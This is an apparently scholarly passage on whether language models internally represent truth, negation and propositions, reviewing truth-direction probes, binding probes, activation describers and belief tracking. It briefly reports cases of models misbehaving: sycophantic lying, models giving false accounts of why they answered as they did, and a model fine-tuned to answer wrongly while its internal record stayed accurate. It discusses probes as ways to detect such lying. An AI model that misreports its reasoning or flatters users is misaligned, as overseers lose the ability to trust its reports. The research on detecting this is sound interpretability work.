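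Their argument about selection raises the old disjunction problem in a new form. They compare training to natural selection, because training keeps the network settings that reduce errors in predicting text. Suppose that this gives a state inside the network a function. The state's response to "not" has helped the network predict text in which people used "not" to deny things. But a state that tracked negation would have helped, and so would a state that tracked the words that usually follow "not" in familiar sentences. Where both would lead to the same predictions on the training text, the history of training gives no reason to choose one over the other, just as the rabbit's history gave no reason to choose between dogs and other things of the same shape. Experimenters can distinguish the two only by using sentences for which they would lead to different predictions.

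Goldstein and Levinstein argue for representation in general, and they mention negative results, including evidence that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with a large collection of special-purpose rules. In a footnote, they leave open whether language models tag sentences as true or false and use the tag to decide what to write. This question matters for every operator that works on truth values. Some researchers have argued that models distinguish truth from falsehood internally, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in earlier work that the studies behind this claim are flawed.

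## Do language models mark statements as true or false internally?

The studies that Levinstein and Herrmann criticised used probes to separate true statements from false ones. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published such a probe, which was more than 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. So the probe had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself. Researchers have since chosen their statements more carefully, and many now think language models have a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

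### How to find a truth direction

Much of the evidence goes back to *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). It studied three sizes of Meta's language model LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It used short statements that were uncontroversially true or false. Some placed cities in countries, some translated Spanish words, and some compared numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

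Marks and Tegmark used interchange interventions to find out where in the model to look. The prompt gave two statements with the labels TRUE and FALSE, and ended with the unlabelled statement that Chicago is in Canada. They copied in activations from a run in which the city was Toronto, one position and layer at a time, and checked when the model's output shifted towards TRUE. It shifted for activations in three places: over the name of the city, over the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, just before the model gives its label. Those over the end of the statement were the most promising, because they could carry information about the whole statement before the model had to label it.

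The simplest way to get a direction from these activations is to subtract one average from another:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ the mean activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark turn θ into what they call a mass-mean probe:

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

where x is the activation of a new statement, after subtracting the overall mean, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose activations had two entries, and true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall mean is (2, 1). A new statement with activation (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 3), its dot product with θ is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe leans towards "true". It ignores the second entry, which might have to do with the topic.

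Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, looks for whatever direction best separates the examples. If the direction for truth and the direction for some other feature are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its answer to cancel the other feature's influence. The result may classify statements very well without being the direction the model uses. (For new statements from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark make a similar correction to the mass-mean probe by replacing θ · x with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ describes how activations vary among the true statements and among the false ones. This improves the classification and leaves θ itself alone.)

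### Transfer, likelihood and interventions

A probe that correctly classifies statements about cities may have learned something specific to cities rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested each probe on topics it was not trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations. It's hard to think of a property other than truth, or something close to it, that would separate both true comparisons from false ones and correct translations from wrong ones. The probes did less well in the smallest model, where activations for comparisons clustered by superficial features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred.

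A probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect likelihood, since true statements about cities, for example, are usually likelier than false ones. In these data, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the 70-billion-parameter model gave it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to text that made no factual claim and ended with either the likeliest next token or the hundredth likeliest. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth diverge, so a probe for likelihood is not the same as a probe for truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false.

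Marks and Tegmark then intervened. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word, added θ to the activations over the end of a false statement, and measured D, the probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE. They scored the effect as

(D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled real truths. For the opposite change they subtracted θ from true statements. The mass-mean directions gave these scores:

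| Statements used to find θ | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction from statements about cities can thus change the model's answers about Spanish. Logistic regression on the same city statements gave a direction that scored only 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13-billion-parameter model, although its probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately. A probe's accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence that the model uses the direction the probe found.

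The last row is awkward because a direction for likelihood also had large effects. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. If so, the interventions used the statements where likelihood is hardest to tell from truth. The classification experiments give a reason to think that the model represents more than likelihood, but these interventions don't show that it uses anything more.

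### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a truth direction could still arise because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than others to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

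The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events. About 2.1 per cent of the labels were "certainly false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have the label in 0.044 per cent of cases, but the actual figure is 0.09 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because annotation schemes of this type normally use the label for events that the article itself reports as not having happened. An article that correctly denies two rumours can therefore have two "certainly false" labels without containing any falsehoods.

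The rest of the argument doesn't depend on those articles, because Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which the assumption holds. Each text consists of a subject and an answer, then another subject and another answer, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ both answers are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised all the facts but ignores whether the first answer was correct can do no better than to give the correct second answer a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first answer can be certain of the second after a true start and spread its bets after a false one. When there are many possible answers, the improvement in its average prediction error approaches

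H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is greatest when ρ is one half.

A transformer with a single layer can do the checking by cancellation. When it processes "France", the layer adds a component for the answer *Paris* and subtracts one for the subject *France*. When it processes a capital, it adds a component for the country the capital belongs to and subtracts one for the capital as an answer. After "France Paris" everything cancels. After "France Rome" the sum is

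*Paris* − *France* + *Italy* − *Rome*

and nothing cancels, so the activation is longer.

Transformers rescale activations to a standard length, a step called normalisation, which turns this difference in length into a difference along a direction. Every activation at the position of the first answer contains the same marker for that position. Suppose the marker, the token's own component and the four components above all have strength 1, and attention averages over the two tokens, so that the four components count half. Before normalisation, the activation has length √2 after a true start and √3 after a false one. Dividing by the length leaves the marker at about 0.71 after a true start and 0.58 after a false one, so a linear probe can separate the two using only the marker. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate them at this position. The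 rescaling also helps the model predict, because it makes the next answer more confident after a true start.

When they trained such a network with ρ = 0.99, it learned in two phases. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of examples, and then assigned nearly all the probability to the correct second answer, even when the first answer was false. True and false texts became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident of the correct second answer when the first was false. The separation still appeared when 99.9 per cent of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

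Ravfogel and colleagues also tested real models. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the correct completion of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ to the activations in one layer tended to make the correct completion more probable again. They also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved throughout training. During training, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 0 to 87.5 per cent, and the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding statements were true rose from 0.38 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

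But the probe was already improving while Pythia was still memorising facts, and the separation built up over many layers instead of being created by normalisation. Real models probably develop their truth directions in some other way, so the toy model mainly shows that learning to predict text can be enough to produce one. In its artificial language, the "true" answer is just the one that usually follows the subject in training. If most of the texts had said that the capital of France was Rome, the same mechanism would have marked "France Paris" as false.

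### Do truth directions meet the standards for belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when a model's internal state counts as a belief. They are looking for a tag that marks a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and that the model combines with other information to produce its output. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

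Accuracy means that the state is mostly right about claims the model should have learned in training. It is required because beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well. Truth directions meet this requirement well. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four types of probe to statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B, and each reached an AUROC of 1.0 on statements it had not seen. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the structure comes from the model's training, not from the probes. But a direction could easily be accurate while tracking a property other than truth, because researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where the true claims are also the ones that scientists accept and that anyone can look up.

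Coherence requires a model's internal truth labels to be consistent with one another. If a model labels "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also label "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Coherence also applies to logical combinations of statements, where results are uneven and depend on the model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that even perfect coherence would not be enough to show that a model marks statements as true, because the label "true in a particular possible world" would be just as coherent as "true".

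They use "uniformity" to mean that the same state, read in the same way, works across subjects. The transfer from numbers to Spanish is evidence of uniformity, but Bao and colleagues found that uniformity varies between models. In Llama-2-7B, true and false statements separated clearly on only one of six topics, the Spanish words. In Llama-3.1-8B they separated on all six, and probes fitted to plain statements also worked on answers to quiz questions.

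*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a wider range: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and several kinds of lying. Linear probes transferred well between most of these. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on lying in situations that invert the usual expectations. The study erased directions one at a time and found some that work for nearly every domain, some for a few, and some for only one. The angle between two probes, adjusted for the spread of the activations, predicted almost perfectly how well one would work in the other's domain (R² = 0.98). The results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes classified simple facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but up to layer 10 they classified the negations of those facts the wrong way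 round. On present evidence, capable models have a broadly shared truth direction, but it doesn't cover everything we would call true or false, and a probe on an early layer may detect something else.

The last standard, use, is the hardest to test, since nobody knows in general how a model turns beliefs into text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is about to walk in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher shifts the model's activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model uses the direction as a belief, it should now recommend the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark tested only whether the model calls a statement TRUE or FALSE after such a shift. The experiment with Llama-3-8B went a little further, because the shift changed how the model completed facts when nobody had asked for a verdict. A belief is more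 than a label because the model can draw practical conclusions from it, but neither experiment required the model to draw one.

### Statements on which a model has no view

A statement can be neither true nor false for a model, though most of these experiments assume that it must be one or the other. For example, if a model's training data never mentioned the city of Bissau, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is in fact false, but it is not false for the model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore distinguishes three cases. Let K be what the model learned in training, and let ζ and ξ be thresholds.

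- A statement φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ.
- It is false for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ.
- It is neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds.

For the third case, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented place names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", as well as medicines and dictionary words. They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary probes, including the mean-difference probe, often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even though the researchers had given these probes a way to abstain.

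Their own method combines three probes, one each for true, false and neither. It also examines every token instead of only the last one. It treats the early tokens as uninformative and looks for the signal in the rest, because a phrase like "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until a country follows. This worked better than the ordinary probes on the original topics and on new ones. They also shifted activations just before the country's name and checked whether the right country gained more probability than a random alternative. Their direction for "true" had an effect of 0.44 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.16 for the mean-difference direction. Marks and Tegmark had found mean differences to be the most effective, so which direction has the largest causal effect seems to depend on the models and the task.

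Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also find that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't exactly opposite. They conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside these models, but this doesn't follow, because the directions can differ in this way even when truth and falsehood are opposites. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at the opposite point (−1, 0), and invented ones at (0, 1). The mean-difference direction that separates true statements from all the others is (1.5, −0.5), and the one for false statements is (−1.5, −0.5). Both also point away from the invented statements, so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.8 instead of −1. The finding does support the claim that invented statements occupy a region of their own.

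It's less clear that this region stands for having no view. Unlike the others, the invented statements contain names that nobody uses, so a probe for "neither" could be detecting unfamiliar words. Herrmann and Levinstein mention the sentence "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". Its words are all familiar, but a model can't have learned whether it is true. If the probe classified it as "neither", that would be much better evidence.

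"Neither" is also different from a third truth value. A model could mark "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" each as "neither", but still mark "the number of stars is either even or odd" as true. The mark would then record what the model can establish, as in the earlier example of the detective.

### Truth, belief, the text or popular opinion?

Even a direction that passed all the tests so far could mean several things. It might mark what is true, what the model itself believes, what the text at hand treats as true, or what most people would say. Marks and Tegmark admit that their statements can't distinguish truth from common belief, because they chose only uncontroversial ones. Three kinds of test statement would separate these readings:

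| Statement and situation | True | Believed by the model | Treated as true by the text | What most people would say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The colour red makes bulls angry", on its own, for a model that knows better | no | no | no verdict | yes |
| "Paris is the capital of France", in a novel where the capital is Lyon | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Lyon is in Spain", on its own, after researchers have trained the model to rely on this | no | yes | no verdict | no |

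For any two of the readings, at least one row gives a "yes" for one and a "no" for the other.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes for ordinary facts also work on fictional truths, such as that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. If so, the probes are responding to something broader than truth about the world. Either the text or popular opinion would explain this. The probes' failure on sycophantic lying is a problem for the belief reading, at least if the model knows that the user is wrong, because a mark of belief should still classify the flattering answer as false. The same study found that chat training moves sycophantic lying further from other kinds of truth in the model's representations.

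The direction may also represent the speaker's reliability. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the idea that language models infer what sort of person would have written a text, and describes earlier work by Joshi and colleagues that applies this idea to truthful and untruthful personas. The toy model fits this idea well, since its network checks the first answer only to estimate how reliable the second is. A single mistake in an otherwise reliable encyclopedia article could test this interpretation. A marker of truth should change at the mistaken sentence and change back at the next one, whereas a marker of the author's reliability should drop slightly and stay lower for a while.

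The belief reading matters most for finding out whether a model is lying, and the row about Lyon tests it. For that test, researchers need evidence of what the model believes that doesn't come from the probe. They could ask it which phrasebook to pack for Lyon, or which embassy to call about a passport lost there. If its answers consistently fit Spain while its truth direction classifies "Lyon is in Spain" as false, the direction does not mark the beliefs that guide the model's behavior.

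## Can researchers read which proposition a model is representing, and how the model treats it?

Researchers can use a truth direction to sort statements they have already written down, but not to find out which proposition a model is representing when nobody has supplied one, or whether the model treats it as a fact, a goal or somebody else's opinion. A list of active concepts isn't enough either, as the earlier example of "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" showed. Chalmers calls the search for both the proposition and the system's attitude to it "propositional interpretability". For example, an AI system that represents that members of some group often fail to get loans might believe this, be trying to bring it about, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

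### A log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers's long-term goal is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes that another program produces from the system's internal computations. His short example, for a chess player, lists the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. No log could list every attitude, because someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One option is to log only the attitudes active at the time. In a neural network, these would be in the activations, while standing beliefs, like those people keep while asleep, would be in the weights.

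Existing methods produce only fragments of such a log. Researchers use causal tracing to find where a network stores a fact. They garble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restore the original activations bit by bit to see which ones bring "Paris" back. They can then adjust the weights there so that the model outputs "Rome" instead. The edited model even generates advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers notes that it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit seems to have changed what follows certain phrases, rather than a proposition that the model can use in either direction. Causal tracing also covers only one fact at a time, which the researcher has to choose beforehand.

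Sparse autoencoders don't have this limitation. The largest one in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, had 34 million entries, with only about 100 active at any time. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. But concepts can form far too many propositions for each to have its own entry, so researchers would still have to work out how the active concepts combine. The labels can also mislead. An entry labelled "sycophancy" may be active because the model is flattering someone, which it could do without having the concept of flattery.

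Chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, consists of sentences that express negation and conditionals explicitly, with words like "not" and "if". It would be a thought log if it were accurate and complete, but Chalmers cites experiments in which models gave false accounts of why they answered as they did, and he expects written reasoning to leave out many of a model's important attitudes.

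### Probes for small worlds

Probes can read whole propositions if the world they describe is small enough for researchers to list them all. The Othello probes did this for propositions such as "There is a black piece on e4". *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) did it for short texts given to two older language models, BART and T5. Some of the texts begin by stating what each of several beakers contains and then describe changes to the contents. To find out what the second beaker contains at the end, the researchers average the model's activations over the words that describe it at the beginning. They also write out each possible answer as a sentence and encode it with the same language model. The probe then picks the answer that best fits the averaged activations.

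The probe always assigns each beaker exactly one content. This is sensible, because a beaker can't be in two states at once, but it means the researchers built the exclusion into the probe. So when the probe correctly labels a beaker green, that isn't evidence that the model represents it as *not red*.

Later work casts doubt on whether models keep an up-to-date picture of such worlds. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested language models' predictions instead of probing the models, and concluded that they either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used stories about objects in boxes and trained a separate probe for each of 100 objects. In Llama-3.1-70B, the activation at the last token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. The model may instead leave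 the information spread across the text and work out a box's contents when a question requires them. If so, a log of the model's active judgments would have no entry for most boxes until a question was asked about them.

### How a model links Greg to Italy

Suppose a model is given "Greg lives in Italy. Ann lives in France." Probes for names and countries could detect all four words, but the same four words occur in "Greg lives in France. Ann lives in Italy." To represent who lives where, the model has to link each name to its country. Researchers call this linking "binding."

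Feng and Steinhardt had proposed in 2023 that each activation is a sum of two parts, one for the word and one for the link:

Z(Greg) = f(Greg) + b(0), Z(Ann) = f(Ann) + b(1)

The activations for Italy and France likewise contain link vectors that match b(0) and b(1). If a researcher adds b(1) − b(0) to Greg's activation and subtracts it from Ann's, the model should answer as if Greg lived in France and Ann in Italy.

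Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used this idea to read propositions out of Tulu-2-13b, a version of LLaMA-2 trained to follow instructions. To find the directions that carry the links, they first erased the links by moving the two names' link vectors to their midpoint, and did the same for the countries. The model could then only guess who lived where. Next they pushed a name in some direction x and a country in some direction y, with opposite pushes for the other pair, and measured F(x, y), the average probability of the correct answers. Where x and y match, F rises above one half. The matrix of second derivatives

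H = ∇ₓ∇ᵧF

records which pairs of directions restore the link. Its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, were enough to swap links between people without changing anything else about them, even in texts about three people, although the researchers had computed H from texts about two.

The strength of the link between two activations is

d(Z₁, Z₂) = Z₁ᵀ U S² Uᵀ Z₂

where U selects the 50 directions and S weights them. Suppose there were only two directions, with equal weights of 1, and the activations had these components along them: Greg (2, 0), Ann (0, 2), Italy (1.5, 0.5) and France (0.5, 1.5). Italy's link to Greg is 1.5×2 + 0.5×0 = 3, and its link to Ann is 1.5×0 + 0.5×2 = 1. For France the numbers are the other way round. The propositional probe attaches each country to the name with the strongest link, so it outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Ann, France).

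In the experiments, each text gave a home country, an occupation and a favourite food for two people, which makes six propositions. The probes learned from simple template sentences. Feng and colleagues also tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of the stories, and compared them with asking the model directly. They then repeated everything with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of the text. The table gives the share of texts for which each method recovered all six propositions and no others:

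| Method | Templates | Stories | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Probes | 97% | 55% | 26% |
| Asking the model, with the instruction | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Probes, with the instruction | 98% | 55% | 24% |

The probes' mistakes on the stories were mostly small. The overlap between their list of propositions and the correct one (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) averaged 0.90. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to answer questions about the Spanish texts incorrectly. Its answers then had no overlap with the truth, while the probes' lists still had an overlap of 0.68.

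These results show that the model can record who goes with what and then give answers that don't match the record. Feng and colleagues describe the record as what the model believes about the text, but the probes detect which words the text links, and a novel or a lie would link them in the same way. When the model is told to answer the opposite, the mismatch can be explained by the model following the instruction.

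### Which logical forms can the probes output?

The output is always a list of simple statements, each with one name and one attribute. Such a list amounts to a conjunction. The probes can't output any other connective, a quantifier or a relation between two people. They don't read the relation itself either, but infer it from the kind of attribute, so that any food goes into a LikesToEat proposition even if the text says that Greg hates it. Assuming that the probes detect every name and country and link them as the sentence does, the procedure would give these results:

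| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| Greg does not live in Italy. | LivesIn(Greg, Italy) |
| Greg lives in Italy or France. | LivesIn(Greg, Italy), LivesIn(Greg, France) |
| If Greg lives in Italy, he speaks Italian. | LivesIn(Greg, Italy) |
| Ann thinks that Greg lives in Italy. | LivesIn(Greg, Italy) |

The country probe might not respond to "Italy" in the first sentence, which would leave the list empty. But a text that never mentions Greg's home would also produce an empty list, so we couldn't infer the negation from it. To output "Greg does not live in Italy", a probe would need to detect "not" and link it to the right proposition, which is the problem of scope. For Ann's opinion, it would need to link Ann to a whole proposition instead of a single word.

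*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes a vector that can be added to the first entity's activation to make a model more likely to answer with the attribute of an entity later in the list. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes two directions that form a grid. Each cell stands for a numbered entity and a numbered relation, such as the second person and the first relation. When the researchers moved an activation into another cell, the model answered with that cell's attribute. This goes beyond Feng and colleagues' probes because the activation also indicates which relation is in question. But the numbers only distinguish the relations from one another, so the meaning of "first relation" has to come from something else.

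Some propositions also depend on who does what to whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) used pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied the word order and grammar so that the one who acts might come first or second. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, a linear probe at the end of the sentence identified who had acted in about 98 per cent of cases when it had been trained on the same pairs of nouns. When it was trained on doctors, nurses, teachers and students, then tested on drivers and passengers, it was right only 28 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the set-up of the probe. At the noun itself, the figure was between 59 and 64 per cent. The models clearly carry information about who acted on whom, but these probes are poor evidence that the models have a general state for *the one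 who acts*.

### Asking another model what an activation means

Instead of building a probe for every logical form, researchers can try to turn activations into words. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced, gives a ranked list of single words. For each layer, a matrix J records how a small change to an activation affects the model's final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are then

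softmax(W · norm(J h))

where h is the activation, norm rescales it and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into word scores. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation generally disposes the model to say at some point.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either to think about a certain thing or not to think about it, then used the lens while the model copied out an unrelated sentence. They tried 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The word for the thing reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial, whichever instruction the model had received. The negative instruction showed up only indirectly. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93 per cent of the trials with that instruction, and "damn" in 82 per cent, but neither ever did with the positive one. They tentatively suggest that the model registers its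 failure to suppress the thought, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might produce these words.

They also acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three concepts fit together. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the part of the activation that the lens reads contains this structure. On this part, their probes correctly identified who had acted in only 57 to 59 per cent of cases, slightly less often than on a random part of the same size. But in one of the three models, erasing the ten most active lens directions at the noun lowered the model's own accuracy about who had acted from 99 to 74 per cent, while erasing ten random directions barely lowered it. So the lens may pick out states that this model uses to bind concepts together, even though nobody can read the binding from the lens's list of words.

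Other methods produce full sentences. In LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, researchers copy activations from a target model into a second language model and fine-tune the second model to answer questions about them. According to Barez and colleagues, a commercial language model writes the questions, the answers and the prompts that produce the activations. The second model therefore learns to answer as a competent reader of the prompt would, whether or not the target model has reached the same conclusions.

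Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on about a million examples of more varied tasks. Some of the questions were of the form "Is this statement true?". In other tasks, the describer had to predict the words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations. To insert an activation v, they add it to the describer's own activation h at a placeholder word, rescaled to the same length:

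h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

One could give such a describer an activation from "The key is not in the chest" and ask whether the key is in the chest. An answer of "No" might not show that the target model had applied "not" to anything, because the describer is also a language model and could have recovered the sentence's words from the activation, then worked out the answer itself. Its training encourages it to recover the words, because it is trained to predict nearby text.

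Researchers call this problem text inversion, and one test for it uses facts that are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only "My name is" and a name. Describers that had not been trained on activations from these fine-tuned models had to identify facts such as the person's favourite food. The describers for three open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time. Describers can therefore report some information that they could not have recovered from the prompt. But each fact simply paired a person with a favourite or a country, so the test doesn't cover "not" or "if". The describers are also often wrong and rarely indicate that they are unsure.

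The output also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes inserting activations from scientific documents into a model without any special training. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the output described the document as empty, but when the prompt was the beginning of an abstract for the model to continue, the output contained some information about the topic. The researchers wanted to use LatentQA for comparison but could not reproduce it from the published code and model.

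A better control for operators would use a sentence that the target model misunderstands. Researchers could fine-tune a model until it consistently treats "Not every key is in the chest" as meaning that the chest holds no keys, then pass its activations to a describer trained only on the original model. If the describer reconstructs the sentence and interprets it independently, its description should be that at least one key is elsewhere, but if it captures the target model's interpretation, the description should be that the chest holds no keys. The same control would work for "if". Researchers could train a model to treat "The lamp is lit if the door is open" as "The door is open if the lamp is lit", then check which meaning appears in the description.

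### Whose belief is it?

Even a method that recovered the right proposition might attribute it to the wrong believer. A model that reads about Ann's mistaken beliefs has to represent them without holding them itself. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct handles stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. For example, Greg fills a bottle with beer and Ann fills a cup with coffee. Interchange interventions suggested that the model labels characters, objects and contents by their order in the story, and stores the labels for Greg and the bottle together at the word "beer". When a question asks what Greg believes about the bottle, the model uses these labels to find the right content and then retrieves the word. If the story says that Greg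 can see Ann, another label links the two, and the model uses it to update Greg's beliefs with what Ann did.

This is binding again, with a character as one of the things to link. But in a story like this one, Greg's belief about the bottle is also correct, so his belief and the facts would lead to the same answer. To separate them, researchers need stories in which someone is wrong:

| Story | The key is in the chest | Ann believes it is |
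|---|---|---|
| Ann puts the key in the chest. | yes | yes |
| Ann puts it in the chest and leaves. Greg moves it to the drawer. | no | yes |
| Ann puts it in the drawer and leaves. Greg moves it to the chest. | yes | no |
| Ann puts it in the drawer. | no | no |

A state for the facts of the story should follow the middle column, and a state for Ann's belief should follow the last column. Changing the state for the facts should also change the model's answer about where the key is, whereas changing the state for Ann's belief should change its prediction of where Ann will look.

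The phrasebook test can also help show whether the model itself endorses a proposition. If a text says "Ann thinks that Lyon is in Spain", a model that only attributes the belief to Ann should predict that she will pack a Spanish phrasebook, but it shouldn't recommend one to other travellers. It also matters whether a negation falls inside or outside the scope of "thinks". "Ann doesn't think that the key is in the chest" can be true because she has no opinion, while "Ann thinks that the key isn't in the chest" requires her to have one.

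Gurnee and colleagues offer some evidence that models internally separate their own attitudes from other people's, though the evidence concerns preferences. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or low food costs. Then they wrote the beginning of its answer so that it seemed to have chosen the option it liked less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker when they made the model choose the option it preferred, state a factual error or attribute an implausible preference to somebody else. In 88 per cent of cases, the model still argued for the option it liked less. The lens thus revealed a conflict that these answers did not, but it didn't reveal which preference conflicted with the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that counts against a general separation of this kind, in which the same directions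 represented an emotion whether the text attributed it to the user, a character or the AI assistant.

### Are propositions the wrong unit?

One could object that belief and desire are crude categories of everyday psychology, and that researchers shouldn't force them on machines that work very differently from people. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long criticised these categories even for humans. Chalmers replies that the categories can change to include generalised attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the current temperature and have a target temperature as its goal. The contents of these attitudes needn't resemble sentences either, since a mouse's internal map of its surroundings can also be accurate or inaccurate. He concedes that one could in principle predict all of a network's behaviour from its algorithm. But an explanation based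 on the algorithm might be too complicated for people to follow, wouldn't give the system's reasons, and would miss patterns that different systems share. He doesn't claim that attitudes are the only good explanation, or that a single set of them must fit each system.

This is a good reason to look for representations of some kind, but it weakens the case for looking for operators. A map that shows the key in the chest rules out its being on the table, without any symbol for "not". The probes for Othello boards and beakers read contents of this sort. "The key is in the chest or on the table" is harder to map, because a map that includes the key must show it in a particular place. A map without the key would not rule out its being in the garden. Two maps could show the two possibilities, but something would have to mark them as alternatives rather than as showing two keys, and that mark would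 function as "or".

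## Does a model's internal truth signal follow negation?

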